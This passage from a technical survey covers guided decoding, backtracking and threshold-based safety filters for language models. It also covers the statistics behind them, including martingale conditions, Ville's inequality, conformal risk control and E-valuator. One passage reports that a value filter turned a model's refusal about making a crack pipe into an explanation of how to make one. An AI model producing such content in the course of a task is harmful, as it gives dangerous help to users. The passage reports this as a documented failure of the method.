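When a program uses estimates V̂ instead, the probabilities may no longer sum to 1. The program has to divide them by their total,

Z(x) = Σ p(a | x) · V̂(xa),

which is the average estimate one token later. Pairing each estimate with the Z of the same prefix, the probability of output y becomes

p(y) · V̂(xₙ)/Z(x₀) × [V̂(x₁)/Z(x₁)] × … × [V̂(xₙ₋₁)/Z(xₙ₋₁)].

The prefix-level martingale condition requires V̂(x) = Z(x). If it holds, every bracket equals 1, and the only remaining error is in V̂(xₙ), the estimate for the completed output. Otherwise, each step can contribute an error, and the errors multiply.

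The table applies this to the two-token example, using the judge's true verdicts for completed outputs. The inflated estimator gives 0.96 after A and 0.48 after B, both 20 percent too high. The last column shows how often the judge approves if guidance affects only the first token and the base model writes the second.

| Estimator | V̂/Z after A | V̂/Z after B | Chance of choosing A | Approval rate |
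|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 66.7% |
| Overconfident | 1.125 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 70% |
| Constant | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Inflated | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.667 | 66.7% |

The overconfident estimator leads to more approval than the exact values because it shifts generation further toward A. Its flaw is that it moves generation further from the base model than the tilt specifies. A designer who cares only about approval would go further and always choose A, for an approval rate of 80 percent.

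Outcome calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary here. The constant estimator satisfies it and provides no guidance, while the inflated one violates it and guides perfectly. Only the ratios between the estimates for different next tokens affect the choice, so multiplying all of them by the same number changes nothing. (In text that can end at any step, inflation would favor continuing over stopping, because the verdict on a completed output isn't inflated.)

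The score-level martingale condition isn't sufficient either. The comma-and-dash estimator satisfies it, but under guidance its first estimates of 0.7 and 0.5 give A a probability of 0.583.

Even the prefix-level condition is stricter than sampling requires. The earlier estimator correctly gives 0.8 after A and 0.4 after B, then returns to 0.6 after a filler token. This drift is entirely predictable, but it does not harm the output, because guidance has already chosen the first token in the right proportions and the filler is the only option at the next step. For outputs that begin with A, the brackets are 0.8/0.6 and 0.6/0.8, which multiply to 1.

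### How small errors add up

A small preference repeated at every token can have a large effect. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with their toy language of a, b and c, whose judge rejects any output that contains a c. The guided model should write a and b equally often. Suppose the estimates are 10 percent too high whenever the latest token is a, and exact otherwise. Guidance then chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1 = 0.524 instead of 0.5.

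Over 400 tokens, this adds about 9.5 a's. The number of a's under the correct distribution has a standard deviation of 10, so the shift is about one standard deviation. Over 1,600 tokens it is about two, because the shift grows in proportion to the length while the standard deviation grows as its square root. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs, rises from about 0.37 to 0.66. No output contains a c, so every output would still pass a correctness check.

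In their second example, the estimates are one token late. The tokens 0 and 1 are equally likely under the base model, and the tilt multiplies an output's probability by e ≈ 2.72 for each 1 it contains, so the guided model should write 1 with probability 0.731. But the estimate for each prefix is the exact average tilt of the prefix one token shorter. Both possible next tokens therefore get the same estimate, and guidance has no effect. Each estimate is within a factor of 1.86 of the correct value and contains useful information about the token before last, but the program can no longer change that token.

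Consistent estimates avoid this accumulation. Suppose every estimate, including those for completed outputs, is within a factor κ of the correct one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for outputs of n tokens, the total variation distance from the target is at most n√(2 log κ) in general, but at most √(2 log κ) if the estimates also satisfy the prefix-level condition. With errors of up to 1 percent, the general bound exceeds 1 by the eighth token and is then uninformative, while the bound for consistent estimates stays at 0.14 for any length. The general bound overstates the distance for the a/b/c language, where the distance at first grows only as the square root of the length.

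These results concern relative errors, whereas training and testing usually measure absolute ones. The difference is greatest when good outputs are rare. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a case where the judge approves exactly one string of binary tokens. If the outputs are 40 tokens long, an estimator could give 0 to every prefix of up to 20 tokens and exact values to longer ones. It would never be wrong by more than one in a million, and its calibration error and Brier score would be almost perfect. Yet a program would have to try about a million different openings before finding an estimate above 0.

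They also rule out a guarantee based on the average relative error over the base model's own prefixes. That average can be tiny even if the estimates are useless on the prefixes that lead to good outputs, because the base model may rarely write those prefixes. For penalized guidance, the requirement is even harder to meet when the penalty weight β is small. With β at 0.1, an error of 0.05 in a regularized value changes the tilt by a factor of 1.65.

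### Estimates that are consistent by construction

A designer can guarantee the prefix-level condition by using an implicit value function, which defines the estimates through a second language model, as Yuan and colleagues do on a logarithmic scale. If q is the second model's next-token probability, set

V̂(xa) = V̂(x) · q(a | x) / p(a | x).

The ratio q/p averages to 1 over the base model's next tokens, so the condition always holds.

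Guidance with these estimates chooses token a with probability p(a | x) · V̂(xa) / V̂(x) = q(a | x), so it reproduces the second model exactly. The quality of the text therefore depends on how well the second model learned the tilted distribution.

The guarantee also holds only for the base model in the formula. If a designer computed q/p from two small models and used it to steer a larger one, the ratios would no longer average to 1 under the larger model's probabilities, and errors could accumulate again.

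There is little evidence that implicit value functions work better in practice. Rohatgi and colleagues cite one earlier experimental paper in which implicit functions seemed to guide individual tokens more effectively than explicit ones, and they offer consistency as an explanation. They did not run this comparison themselves, and they caution that implicit functions may be harder to learn. Their theorem compares estimates with the same relative error, so a much more accurate explicit estimator could still produce better text.

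### Resampling several drafts at once

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo can use inconsistent estimates because it corrects for them during generation. Zhao and colleagues apply it to language models, using estimates they call twists in place of each prefix's average tilt. The program writes K drafts in parallel and repeats three steps.

1. Extend each draft by one token, drawn from a chosen set of probabilities called the proposal.
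2. Give each draft a weight: the token's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the proposal, times the new estimate divided by the old one.
3. Draw K drafts from the current ones, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Drafts with high weights tend to multiply and those with low weights tend to disappear.

At the last token, the program uses the true tilt of the completed output in place of the new estimate. It then picks one of the completed drafts as its final output, with probability proportional to the draft's last weight.

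If the proposal is the base model itself, the weight is V̂(xa)/V̂(x), so the estimates affect the text only through resampling. Zhao and colleagues prove that another proposal minimizes the variance of the weights at each step, namely the ordinary guided probabilities p(a | x) · V̂(xa) / Z(x). The weight then simplifies to

Z(x) / V̂(x),

whichever token the program draws. This is the inverse of the bracket in the formula for imperfect guidance, so the weights undo the distortion. They equal 1 at every prefix exactly when the prefix-level martingale condition holds, and resampling then has nothing to correct.

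With the overconfident estimator in the two-token example, 75 percent of drafts begin with A. These drafts each have a weight of 0.8/0.9 = 0.889, while drafts that begin with B each have a weight of 0.4/0.3 = 1.333. The weighted shares are 0.75 × 0.889 = 0.667 for A and 0.25 × 1.333 = 0.333 for B, which are the correct values.

A few drafts correct only part of the error. With one draft, there are no others to choose from, so the chance of A stays at 0.75. It falls to 0.71 with two drafts and 0.68 with ten. Long outputs need more drafts, since resampling at every token can leave all the drafts descended from a few early ones.

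Resampling can also make otherwise harmless drift harmful. With the estimator that returns to 0.6 after a filler token, plain guidance already produces A and B in the right proportions. But at the filler, resampling gives drafts that begin with A a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and those that begin with B a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which pushes the population to an even split. The next weights push it back. With many drafts the two errors cancel, but with few, the first resampling step may eliminate every draft that begins with A.

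Multiplying the average weights from each step also gives an unbiased estimate of the average tilt at the prompt, even if the twists are poor. When the tilt is 1 or 0, the average tilt is the prompt's approval probability. Zhao and colleagues also derive lower and upper bounds on the logarithm of the average tilt, and the gap between these bounds limits how far the sampled text can be from the target distribution. The upper bound requires at least one exact sample from the target, which the procedure protects from elimination.

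A designer can also make the weights more even before generation starts. Zhao and colleagues describe a training loss that penalizes the squared difference between log V̂(x) and log Z(x). This is TD learning on a logarithmic scale, which suits guidance because it penalizes relative errors. Training still needs the true tilt as a fixed target at the end of the output.

### Erasing a mistake

A program can also remove tokens it has already generated when later estimates suggest they were bad choices. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) first study a perfect verifier, which outputs yes if a prefix has any acceptable completion and no otherwise. When the final judgment is pass or fail, this output is the best judgment that any completion of the prefix could receive.

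Such a verifier can greatly reduce the number of calls to the base model. Suppose the only acceptable output is a string of 20 zeros and the base model writes 0 and 1 with equal probability. Generating complete outputs until one passes takes about 21 million calls on average, while checking each token with the verifier and redrawing the bad ones takes an average of 40.

But the verifier doesn't give the right proportions. Suppose the judge accepts any three-token string that contains at least one 0. Seven strings qualify, so each should have probability 1/7. The verifier accepts every first and second token, then forces a 0 after 11. The string 110 therefore has probability 1/4, and each of the others has 1/8. The verifier accepts 11 and 00 equally because both can still succeed, even though 11 has only one acceptable completion and 00 has two.

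Botta and colleagues propose that when a trained verifier rejects a prefix, the program should erase the last few tokens and replace them with the base model's most likely choices. The program may do this only a limited number of times per output.

They tested the rule on a small model that completes strings of matched brackets, using 10,000 prompts unlike most of its training data. Allowing up to four erasures of four tokens each reduced failures from 462 to 200. When the model sampled only from its more probable tokens, the erasures reduced failures from 240 to 179.

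In a second experiment, CodeLlama wrote test cases for a Python function. The score was the number of distinct correct cases divided by the 800 requested.

| Method | Distinct correct cases |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 66.0% |
| Best of two candidates for each line | 68.4% |
| Best of eight candidates for each line | 55.9% |
| Erasing, with a random verifier | 66.3% |
| Erasing, with the trained verifier | 71.4% |
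| Erasing, with a perfect rule-based verifier | 71.9% |

The random verifier's result suggests that the gain came from the verifier's judgment and not from rewriting alone. The evidence is modest, since the standard errors for ordinary sampling and the best of two were about 4 points. The trained verifier came so close to the perfect one that Botta and colleagues suspect the language model was the limiting factor. Erasing ten tokens at a time instead of four lowered the score to 62.2 percent. The rule doesn't specify how many tokens to erase or how often, and replacing the erased tokens with the most likely choices moves the output away from the target proportions.

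### Backtracking with the right probabilities

Rohatgi and colleagues derive the probability of going back from the estimates themselves. Their method, VGB, treats generation as a random walk on the tree of prefixes, where each move adds a token or removes the last one. At prefix x, it assigns

- weight p(a | x) · V̂(xa) to adding token a, as in ordinary guidance;
- weight V̂(x) to removing the last token.

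It then picks a move in proportion to these weights. (In the version they analyze, the walk also stays where it is half the time, a standard device to make sure it settles down.) The weights for adding a token sum to Z(x), so the chance of going back, when the walk moves, is

V̂(x) / (V̂(x) + Z(x)).

If the martingale condition holds at x, the probability of going back is one half. It is higher if the estimate for x was too high given the estimates that follow, and lower if it was too low. In the one-step-delay example, the program gets information about each token only after writing it. VGB then goes back 65 percent of the time after a 0 and 41 percent after a 1, so it tends to replace the zeros.

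The walk produces the right proportions because, in the long run, it moves between any two adjacent prefixes equally often in each direction. Suppose it visits each unfinished prefix x in proportion to p(x) · (V̂(x) + Z(x)). Moves from x to xa then occur in proportion to p(x) · p(a | x) · V̂(xa), which equals p(xa) · V̂(xa). Moves from xa back to x occur at the same rate. A completed output y has no continuations, so the walk visits it in proportion to p(y) · V̂(y). If the program uses the true tilt there, completed outputs appear in the target proportions, and errors in the earlier estimates affect only how long the walk takes.

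Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced a walk of this kind in 1989 to turn rough counts of a problem's solutions into nearly uniform random samples of those solutions. Rohatgi and colleagues extend the walk to any base model and tilt.

Their main theorem assumes that every estimate for an unfinished prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of the exact value and that the true tilt is available for complete outputs. The walk then needs on the order of n²(1 + ε)⁴ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors. It may end at an unfinished prefix, so the program may have to repeat the run about n times, for a total of order n³. Making the walk stay longer at complete outputs reduces this total to order n². Ordinary guidance takes n steps, while generating complete outputs until one passes can take exponentially many.

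A second theorem does not require the true tilt, only that the relative errors be small on average over the prefixes of target outputs. Its guarantee is much weaker. For example, with 100 tokens and average errors of 10 percent, it ensures that outputs making up 90 percent of the target distribution keep at least about 1/58,000 of their correct probability. That loss is large, but it does not grow exponentially with length as it can under ordinary guidance. The bound on the number of moves also grows as the fifth power of the length.

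### What backtracking gains and costs

The experiments used a faster version that stops at the first completed output. It no longer guarantees correct proportions, and Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can bias the results. In the two-token example, this version would remove about half of the distortion with either estimator. The correct probability of choosing A is 0.667. With the overconfident estimator, ordinary guidance would choose A with probability 0.75, and the faster version with probability 0.712. With the constant estimator, these probabilities would be 0.5 and 0.59.

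The first experiment used estimators trained for the a/b/c language, with outputs of 5 to 10 tokens. VGB's outputs were closer to the target distribution than those of ordinary guidance, and its advantage grew with output length. The number of moves VGB made rose roughly with the square of the length when the estimators had plenty of training data, and probably faster when they had little.

Another task deliberately delayed useful information. Each block of four or five binary tokens ended in a token that revealed whether the earlier ones contained an even or odd number of ones, and the judge required an even number. Neural networks quickly learn to read this final token but are slow to learn to compute the property themselves. Ordinary guidance therefore made mistakes that became obvious one token later, when it could only start again. Except early in training, VGB found acceptable outputs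 in less time, and its advantage grew as outputs got longer.

The bracket task used a language model trained on strings whose brackets were mostly square. The prompt contained 16 round brackets, and the base model completed it correctly only 2.8 percent of the time. Each method produced 3,000 completions using learned estimates but no true verdicts. A step is one move for VGB and one candidate token for the methods that compare several candidates.

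| Method | Steps per output | Correct | Distinct correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Ordinary guidance | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Choosing the best candidate at every token was the most accurate method but produced little variety. VGB was nearly as accurate and produced much more variety, but it took 23 times as many steps as ordinary guidance. Adding momentum, which makes VGB's walk less likely to reverse direction, cut the number of steps by four-fifths. But in a separate test of proportions, VGB with momentum did no better than ordinary guidance.

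That test used 12 prompts and true verdicts at the end, and compared where each method placed its opening brackets with where they belonged. The error averaged 0.39 for ordinary guidance and 0.25 for VGB, which did better on every prompt. But the base model could also sample the exact distribution by writing complete outputs until one was correct. This took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB, and required no value estimates. On outputs this short, backtracking saved little over an exact method. Its theoretical advantage is on long outputs, where getting a correct one by repeated sampling would take too many attempts.

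Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, then wrote Python test cases under guidance. VGB's error in the lengths of the test lists was 70 (standard error 8), compared with 92 (standard error 7) for ordinary guidance. The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the lists and the number of distinct cases.

The benefit of backtracking also depends on how much information about earlier tokens the estimator receives. In this task, VGB was more accurate than ordinary guidance when the estimator used an average of the language model's internal features over all the tokens written so far, but not when it used only the features at the latest token. If the estimator's input no longer reflects an early mistake, its estimates can't show that the program should go back to it.

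A last experiment needed no trained estimator. Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a sentence of 32 tokens without the letter "e", which it did unaided in only 6 of 10,000 attempts. The usual method is to forbid any token that contains an "e" and sample from the rest. This amounts to guiding generation with a nearly constant estimate, because all prefixes of a given length that have obeyed the rule get the same score. One output contained the word "hamburgars" because the model had already written most of the word and could obey the rule only by misspelling it. An exact value would have been low as soon as the word began. VGB could go back and choose another word, and GPT-4o-mini, judging pairs of sentences, more often favored VGB's for coherence.

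All these outputs had at most 50 tokens. If the number of moves grows quadratically with length, a 1,000-token output would take roughly a million, and each move requires estimates for many possible next tokens (Rohatgi and colleagues sampled 32 candidates when the vocabulary was large). A designer could make each move add or remove a block of 50 tokens, so a 1,000-token output would have 20 steps. No one has tested whether trained estimates are accurate enough for this on long reasoning.

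### Searching for the best output

Beam search keeps only the partial outputs with the highest estimates at each step. Like other methods that only rank candidates, it needs neither calibration nor the martingale condition. But the estimates must correctly order all the partial outputs being compared, including those with different beginnings. The estimator that returns to 0.6 after a filler token does no harm to sampling, but beam search could not use it to choose between A and B at that point.

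To find the best output, a search should rank partial outputs by the best final judgment each can still achieve. If these values are exact, beam search succeeds even if it keeps only one partial output. If it ranks by exact averages instead, it can miss the best output, as Rohatgi and colleagues show with binary outputs. In a 20-token version of their example, outputs that begin with 1 always score 2/1,024, or about 0.002. Outputs that begin with 0 score 1 if the last ten tokens are all 0 and 0 otherwise, so their average is 1/1,024.

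Beam search that keeps 512 or fewer partial outputs selects those with the higher average score, so it discards every output that begins with 0 and ends with a score of 0.002. Sampling in proportion to the same exact values begins with 0 a third of the time and then reaches a score of 1, so its average score is above 0.33. Rohatgi and colleagues add that beam search does better in other cases, so neither method is always better for maximizing a score.

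Best-of-N sampling generates N complete outputs and keeps the one with the highest final score. It needs only a judge that can rank complete outputs, not estimates for partial ones. It can succeed only if at least one of the N outputs is good. In the a/b/c language, the base model writes an acceptable 100-token output about once in 400 quadrillion attempts.

The two approaches can be combined. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, under their average-error assumption, taking the best of several VGB outputs comes close to the target distribution's average score under any pass-or-fail judge. The number of outputs needed grows only in proportion to output length.

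## Using estimates to stop or filter an output

When a program abandons an answer or blocks a word because its estimate is below a threshold, the decision depends on the size of the estimate, not only on how it compares with other estimates. If every estimate were half the exact value, an answer with a 60 percent chance of success would be estimated at 0.30, and a program that gives up below 0.35 would abandon it.

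### Giving up on an answer

*Knowing When to Quit* assigns a fixed worth to giving up, such as by passing the question to a person or a stronger model. The program stops as soon as the partial output's value falls below that worth. If giving up is worth 0.5 in the two-token example, the program stops after B and continues after A. The average result is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, compared with 0.6 for always finishing. When the values are exact, this rule provably never does worse than always finishing.

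Estimates only have to fall on the correct side of the threshold. When the fallback is worth 0.5, the overconfident estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 lead to the same decisions as calibrated ones. But if the fallback is worth 0.35, the estimate of 0.3 makes the program stop after B, even though finishing is worth 0.4, and the average result falls to 0.575.

Even with exact values, the rule can stop too early. If the fallback is worth 0.65, the program stops before the first token because the starting value of 0.6 is lower. Waiting for one token and stopping only after B would give 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.725. The exact value is calculated as if the base model will always finish the text, so it leaves out the option of stopping later. *Knowing When to Quit* proves that the rule does at least as well as a single check at a fixed position if prefixes with low values cannot recover before that position.

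The experiments used a small network that took the language model's internal features as input. Phi-3 solved 16 percent of OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems. When the rule stopped 90 percent of its answers, 64 percent of the remaining ones were correct, compared with 34 percent for the baseline methods. Qwen2.5 solved 43 percent of the problems, and 91 percent of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 75 percent for the best baseline. These comparisons fix the share of stopped answers rather than the threshold, so they test how well the estimates rank answers, not whether the estimated values are accurate.

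### Ville's inequality

A program that checks its threshold at every token has many chances to stop a good answer by mistake. A theorem Jean Ville published in 1939 limits the total risk for martingales. If a martingale is never negative and starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches k is at most 1/k, however many steps it takes. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains this in terms of gambling, where the chance of ever doubling your money in a sequence of fair bets is at most one half.

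Suppose a gambler starts with 1, makes only fair bets, and quits on reaching k. The gambler's average wealth stays at 1. If the gambler reaches k with probability q, those cases contribute at least q × k to the average, and the other cases contribute at least 0. So q × k is at most 1.

Statisticians use such a process, called a test martingale, to measure evidence against a hypothesis. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the wealth of a gambler whose bets are fair if the hypothesis is true. If the gambler grows rich, that is evidence that the hypothesis is false. Researchers can check the wealth after every observation and stop whenever they like without raising the error rate, which ordinary significance tests don't allow.

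Dividing exact values by their starting value gives a martingale of this kind. An answer that starts with a 10 percent chance of success therefore has at most a 20 percent chance of ever reaching an exact value of 0.5.

### Filtering out risky tokens

Einbinder and colleagues apply the inequality to safety. In their method, value-filtered decoding, the base model proposes a token, and the program rejects it if the resulting prefix has a value below a threshold c. The base model then proposes another. The tokens that pass keep their relative probabilities, so the program samples token a after prefix x with probability

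p(a | x) / (total probability of the tokens that pass).

Of all the ways to avoid tokens valued below c, this one stays closest to the base model in KL divergence.

With exact values, the filter cannot lower the expected safety of a response. By the martingale property, the average value one token later equals the current value, which is at least c if the current prefix has passed the filter. Removing next tokens with values below c can therefore only raise the average. Einbinder and colleagues extend this argument to whole responses by working backward from the last token. After a prefix that passes, the filter always leaves at least one next token, because some token must have a value at least as high as the average.

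Exact values would make every filtered response safe for any threshold c above 0, if the filter found an acceptable first token. A completed unsafe response has a value of 0, so the filter would reject its last token. The threshold would only determine how early the filter intervened. Learned estimates may miss an unsafe ending, so with them the threshold also affects how safe the responses are.

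The cost of filtering is that it sometimes changes a response that would have been safe anyway. To bound this, Einbinder and colleagues track the odds that a response will be unsafe, relative to the odds at the start:

S(x) = [(1 − V(x)) / V(x)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p],

where p is the base model's probability of a safe response to the prompt. By Bayes's rule, S is the probability of the tokens so far among unsafe responses, divided by their probability among safe ones. This makes it a test martingale for the hypothesis that the response will be safe. In the two-token example, with approval in place of safety, S is 0.375 after A and 2.25 after B. Two-thirds of approved outputs begin with A, so the average among them is 1.

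The value falls below c exactly when S rises above a fixed level, and Ville's inequality gives

P(value ever falls below c, if the response is safe) ≤ [c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p].

If every prompt has probability p = 0.95 of a safe response, the filter disturbs at most 0.6 percent of safe responses at c = 0.1 and 5.3 percent at c = 0.5. For a mixture of prompts, the bound averages (1 − p)/p over the safe responses. That average depends only on the overall share of safe responses, so any mixture with 95 percent safe responses has the same bounds. The bound is weaker for individual prompts that the base model often answers unsafely. At c = 0.5, the bound for a prompt with p = 0.5 is 100 percent, so it guarantees no protection.

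### Restoring the guarantee for learned estimates

The bound can fail for learned estimates, even if they satisfy outcome calibration, because they may not be martingales. Suppose 95 percent of responses are safe and the first token determines which ones. At each later token, an estimator gives 0.45 to all the unsafe responses and to 4.3 percent of the safe ones, selected afresh each time based on irrelevant details of the text. It gives 1 to the other safe responses. These estimates satisfy outcome calibration at every token, because 45 percent of the responses with an estimate of 0.45 are safe. But within 50 tokens, 89 percent of safe responses will have had an estimate below 0.5 at least once, compared with the bound of 5.3 percent for exact values.

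The earlier estimates reveal the fault, since a 0.45 that follows a 1 always belongs to a safe response. Wilkinson and Ferro's condition rules out such estimates by requiring each forecast to be calibrated given all the earlier ones. The condition is also enough to guarantee the bound on needless interventions, so the estimates don't have to be exact. For example, a constant estimate of 0.95 satisfies the condition and never triggers an intervention with any threshold below 0.95.

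If the estimates don't satisfy even that condition, a designer can set the threshold from held-out data. Einbinder and colleagues do this with a method from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). The base model answers new prompts, and the designer records the lowest estimate along each safe response. A threshold c would have disturbed exactly the safe responses whose lowest estimate is below c.

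With 999 safe responses and a target of 5 percent, the designer raises c as far as possible while disturbing no more than 49 of them. If a new safe response comes from the same source, its lowest estimate is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The filter disturbs it only if it ranks among the lowest 50, which happens 5 percent of the time. For other kinds of loss, the general rule is to choose the least cautious setting that satisfies

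(total loss on n held-out cases + largest possible loss) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

The extra term allows for the worst that the new case could do.

This guarantee holds for any estimator, however poor. But with a poor estimator, the designer must choose a low threshold, which may not make the responses much safer. The guarantee also requires that the loss never fall as c rises. Needless interventions meet this requirement, because raising c can only disturb more safe responses. If a loss doesn't meet it, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show.

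The target is also an average over possible sets of held-out data, so any one set may produce a threshold that fails to meet it. When Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on finding tumors in medical images, their target was to miss 10 percent of tumor pixels. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

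### Thresholds and reweighting

Controlled Decoding instead reweights tokens by exp(λV̂), where λ is the inverse of the penalty weight β, so errors in V̂ affect every token. Those errors would affect a filter only if they moved a token's estimate across the threshold.

Suppose the estimates in the two-token example can be wrong by up to 0.05. At c = 0.6, the filter always chooses A despite these errors. At c = 0.42, it would also always choose A with exact values, but an estimate of 0.45 for B lets B through and cuts A's share from 100 to 50 percent. Reweighting with λ = 2 gives A a share of 69 percent with exact values and at least 65 percent with the errors. Einbinder and colleagues prove that errors of size η can shift the reweighted probabilities by a total variation distance of at most tanh(λη/2). For η = 0.05, this bound is 0.05 at λ = 2 and 0.24 at λ = 10. The filter is therefore more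 robust than reweighting when few tokens have values near c, especially if λ is large, and less robust when many do.

Another of their theorems compares the average value of the tokens chosen by the filter and by reweighting when every error pushes an estimate toward c. The filter's average is higher under fairly broad conditions, but the filter requires every token to reach c, while reweighting only has to reach c on average. In a simulation with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and c = 0.65, the filter would lead by about 0.18 without errors. Its lead fell to 0.17 with errors of 0.05 and to 0.11 with errors of 0.2, so the errors did not cause its advantage.

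### What the filter did in practice

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter mainly on Mistral 7B, with Llama 3.1 8B judging which responses were safe. Their estimator separated safe from unsafe responses well, with an AUROC of about 0.95, but its expected calibration error was between 0.13 and 0.20. The training loss may be partly responsible, because it gave unsafe examples more than twice the weight of safe ones. Under ordinary log loss, that weighting would turn a true 0.9 probability of being safe into an estimate of 0.79. The loss also gave less weight to easy examples and penalized changes between successive estimates. The thresholds therefore could not be read as probabilities, but setting them from held-out data kept the rate of needless interventions close to the target.

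The table gives results for HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpful and harmful requests. Without the filter, 84 percent of responses were safe.

| Target for needless interventions | Responses left unchanged | Safe responses | Helpful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

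At the 5 percent target, the filter changed about 17 percent of responses but made them no safer overall. At most about 4 of those 17 points were needless interventions, so most of the changed responses would have been unsafe without the filter. The filter evidently detected these responses without making them safe. This can happen when the threshold is low, because a response whose estimate stays just above it is still likely to be unsafe. Safety clearly improved only at targets of 25 percent or more.

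An intervention can also do harm. When a user asked how to make a crack pipe, the base model's answer turned into a warning. After the filter replaced a few words early in that answer, the new version explained how to make one.

At a given level of safety, the filter kept responses much closer to the base model's than three reweighting and search methods did. Its balance of safety and helpfulness was similar or better on two datasets but no better on the third, PKU-SafeRLHF.

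Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the estimates and report that the filter's responses were safer than Controlled Decoding's in 14 of 15 settings. This is weak evidence that the filter is robust to noise, since it was safer mainly because it steered the model more strongly. They ran Controlled Decoding with λ = 0.2, so the largest possible difference in value would change the odds between two tokens by only 22 percent. The heaviest noise lowered Controlled Decoding's share of safe responses by at most 1.5 points on any dataset, but it lowered the filter's share by 6 points on one dataset and 3 on another.

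### A sequential test for any score

A calibrated score can still produce far more false alarms than its threshold suggests. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2026) gives an example in which a score is 0.005 for 99 percent of an AI agent's attempts at a task and 0.5 for the rest, and both numbers match the true success rates. Someone who wants to stop no more than 1 percent of successful attempts might stop every attempt that scores below 0.01. But only about 1 percent of all attempts succeed, and about half of those are in the low-scoring group, so the rule stops about 50 percent of successful attempts. The threshold only limits the share of stopped attempts that would have succeeded. The formula for the safety filter accounts for this difference through the factor (1 − p)/p, which is about 100 here and makes the bound useless.

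E-valuator instead compares the whole sequence of scores with those from past attempts. After each step t, it computes

Mₜ = (probability of these scores among failed attempts) / (probability of these scores among successful attempts).

Among successful attempts, this ratio is a test martingale. If the probabilities were exact, a program could stop an attempt when the ratio reached 1/α, and by Ville's inequality it would stop at most a fraction α of the attempts that would have succeeded. The scores could be on any scale, and higher scores could even indicate worse attempts, as long as the scores differed between successes and failures. On failed attempts, the average logarithm of this ratio grows faster than that of any other test martingale based on the scores.

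The probabilities are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a simple classifier for each step to predict success from the scores so far. If g is its prediction and π is the overall success rate, the estimated ratio is

[(1 − g) / g] × [π / (1 − π)].

This is the same formula as S for the safety filter, with g in place of the exact value, so an accurate classifier would turn the original scores into forecasts that are calibrated given their own history.

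Because the classifier may be wrong, E-valuator sets its threshold from a separate set of successful attempts instead of using 1/α. It records the highest ratio each attempt reached and places the threshold near the top of those values. The designer chooses a limit on the false-alarm rate and a small probability δ that the threshold will exceed that limit. For an overall target of 10 percent, Sadhuka and colleagues use a limit of 9 percent and a δ of 1 percent, which requires at least 49 successful attempts. For a target of 1 percent, the same 9-to-1 split requires 765. If there are fewer successful attempts than required, the method never stops any output.

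A guarantee on false alarms can come from calibrated estimates or from testing the decision rule on held-out data. If the estimates are calibrated given their own history, Ville's inequality bounds the false-alarm rate for every threshold at once. Held-out data can show how often a particular rule raises false alarms even if the estimates are miscalibrated. This second guarantee assumes that new attempts resemble the held-out ones, so it no longer holds if the agent, the scorer or the mix of tasks changes. Only exact values would give a separate bound for each task.

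Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions, and it kept the false alarm rate below the target on all of them. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, where an agent searches for facts to answer questions, with a target rate of 40 percent. The Ville method compares the estimated ratios with a threshold of 1/α, except at the last step, where it uses a lower, random threshold.

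| Method | False alarms | Failed attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores, stop below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratios, Ville threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Original scores, held-out threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The held-out threshold controlled false alarms even with the original scores, but using the ratios caught twice as many failures.

Savings in computation were less impressive. On the MATH benchmark, E-valuator kept 86 percent of the agent's original accuracy while using 84 percent of the tokens. Skipping a random 16 percent of problems would have kept 84 percent of the accuracy with the same number of tokens. The other methods needed more than 98 percent of the tokens to reach similar accuracy, which is worse than random skipping.

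### Stopping once the answer has settled

Programs can also stop a long piece of reasoning because the model already has its answer. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) use held-out problems to set one threshold for accepting the current answer and another for giving up. The first threshold keeps the rate of wrong early answers below a chosen limit. They found that the threshold needed for a given error rate varied greatly between confidence signals.

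The threshold for giving up rises over time, so the model's confidence has to rise with it. This would be a strange requirement for exact values, which are never expected to rise while the base model is writing. It makes more sense for the signals that Wang and colleagues use, which measure confidence in the answer the model would give if it stopped now, because more reasoning can be expected to improve that answer.

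*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) presents CES, a method that needs no held-out data. CES tracks a signal such as how long the model's provisional answer has stayed the same. An imaginary gambler bets that the signal will be above its slow-moving average, and the program accepts the answer when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α. A second gambler bets that the signal will fall, and the program gives up if the second gambler wins first.

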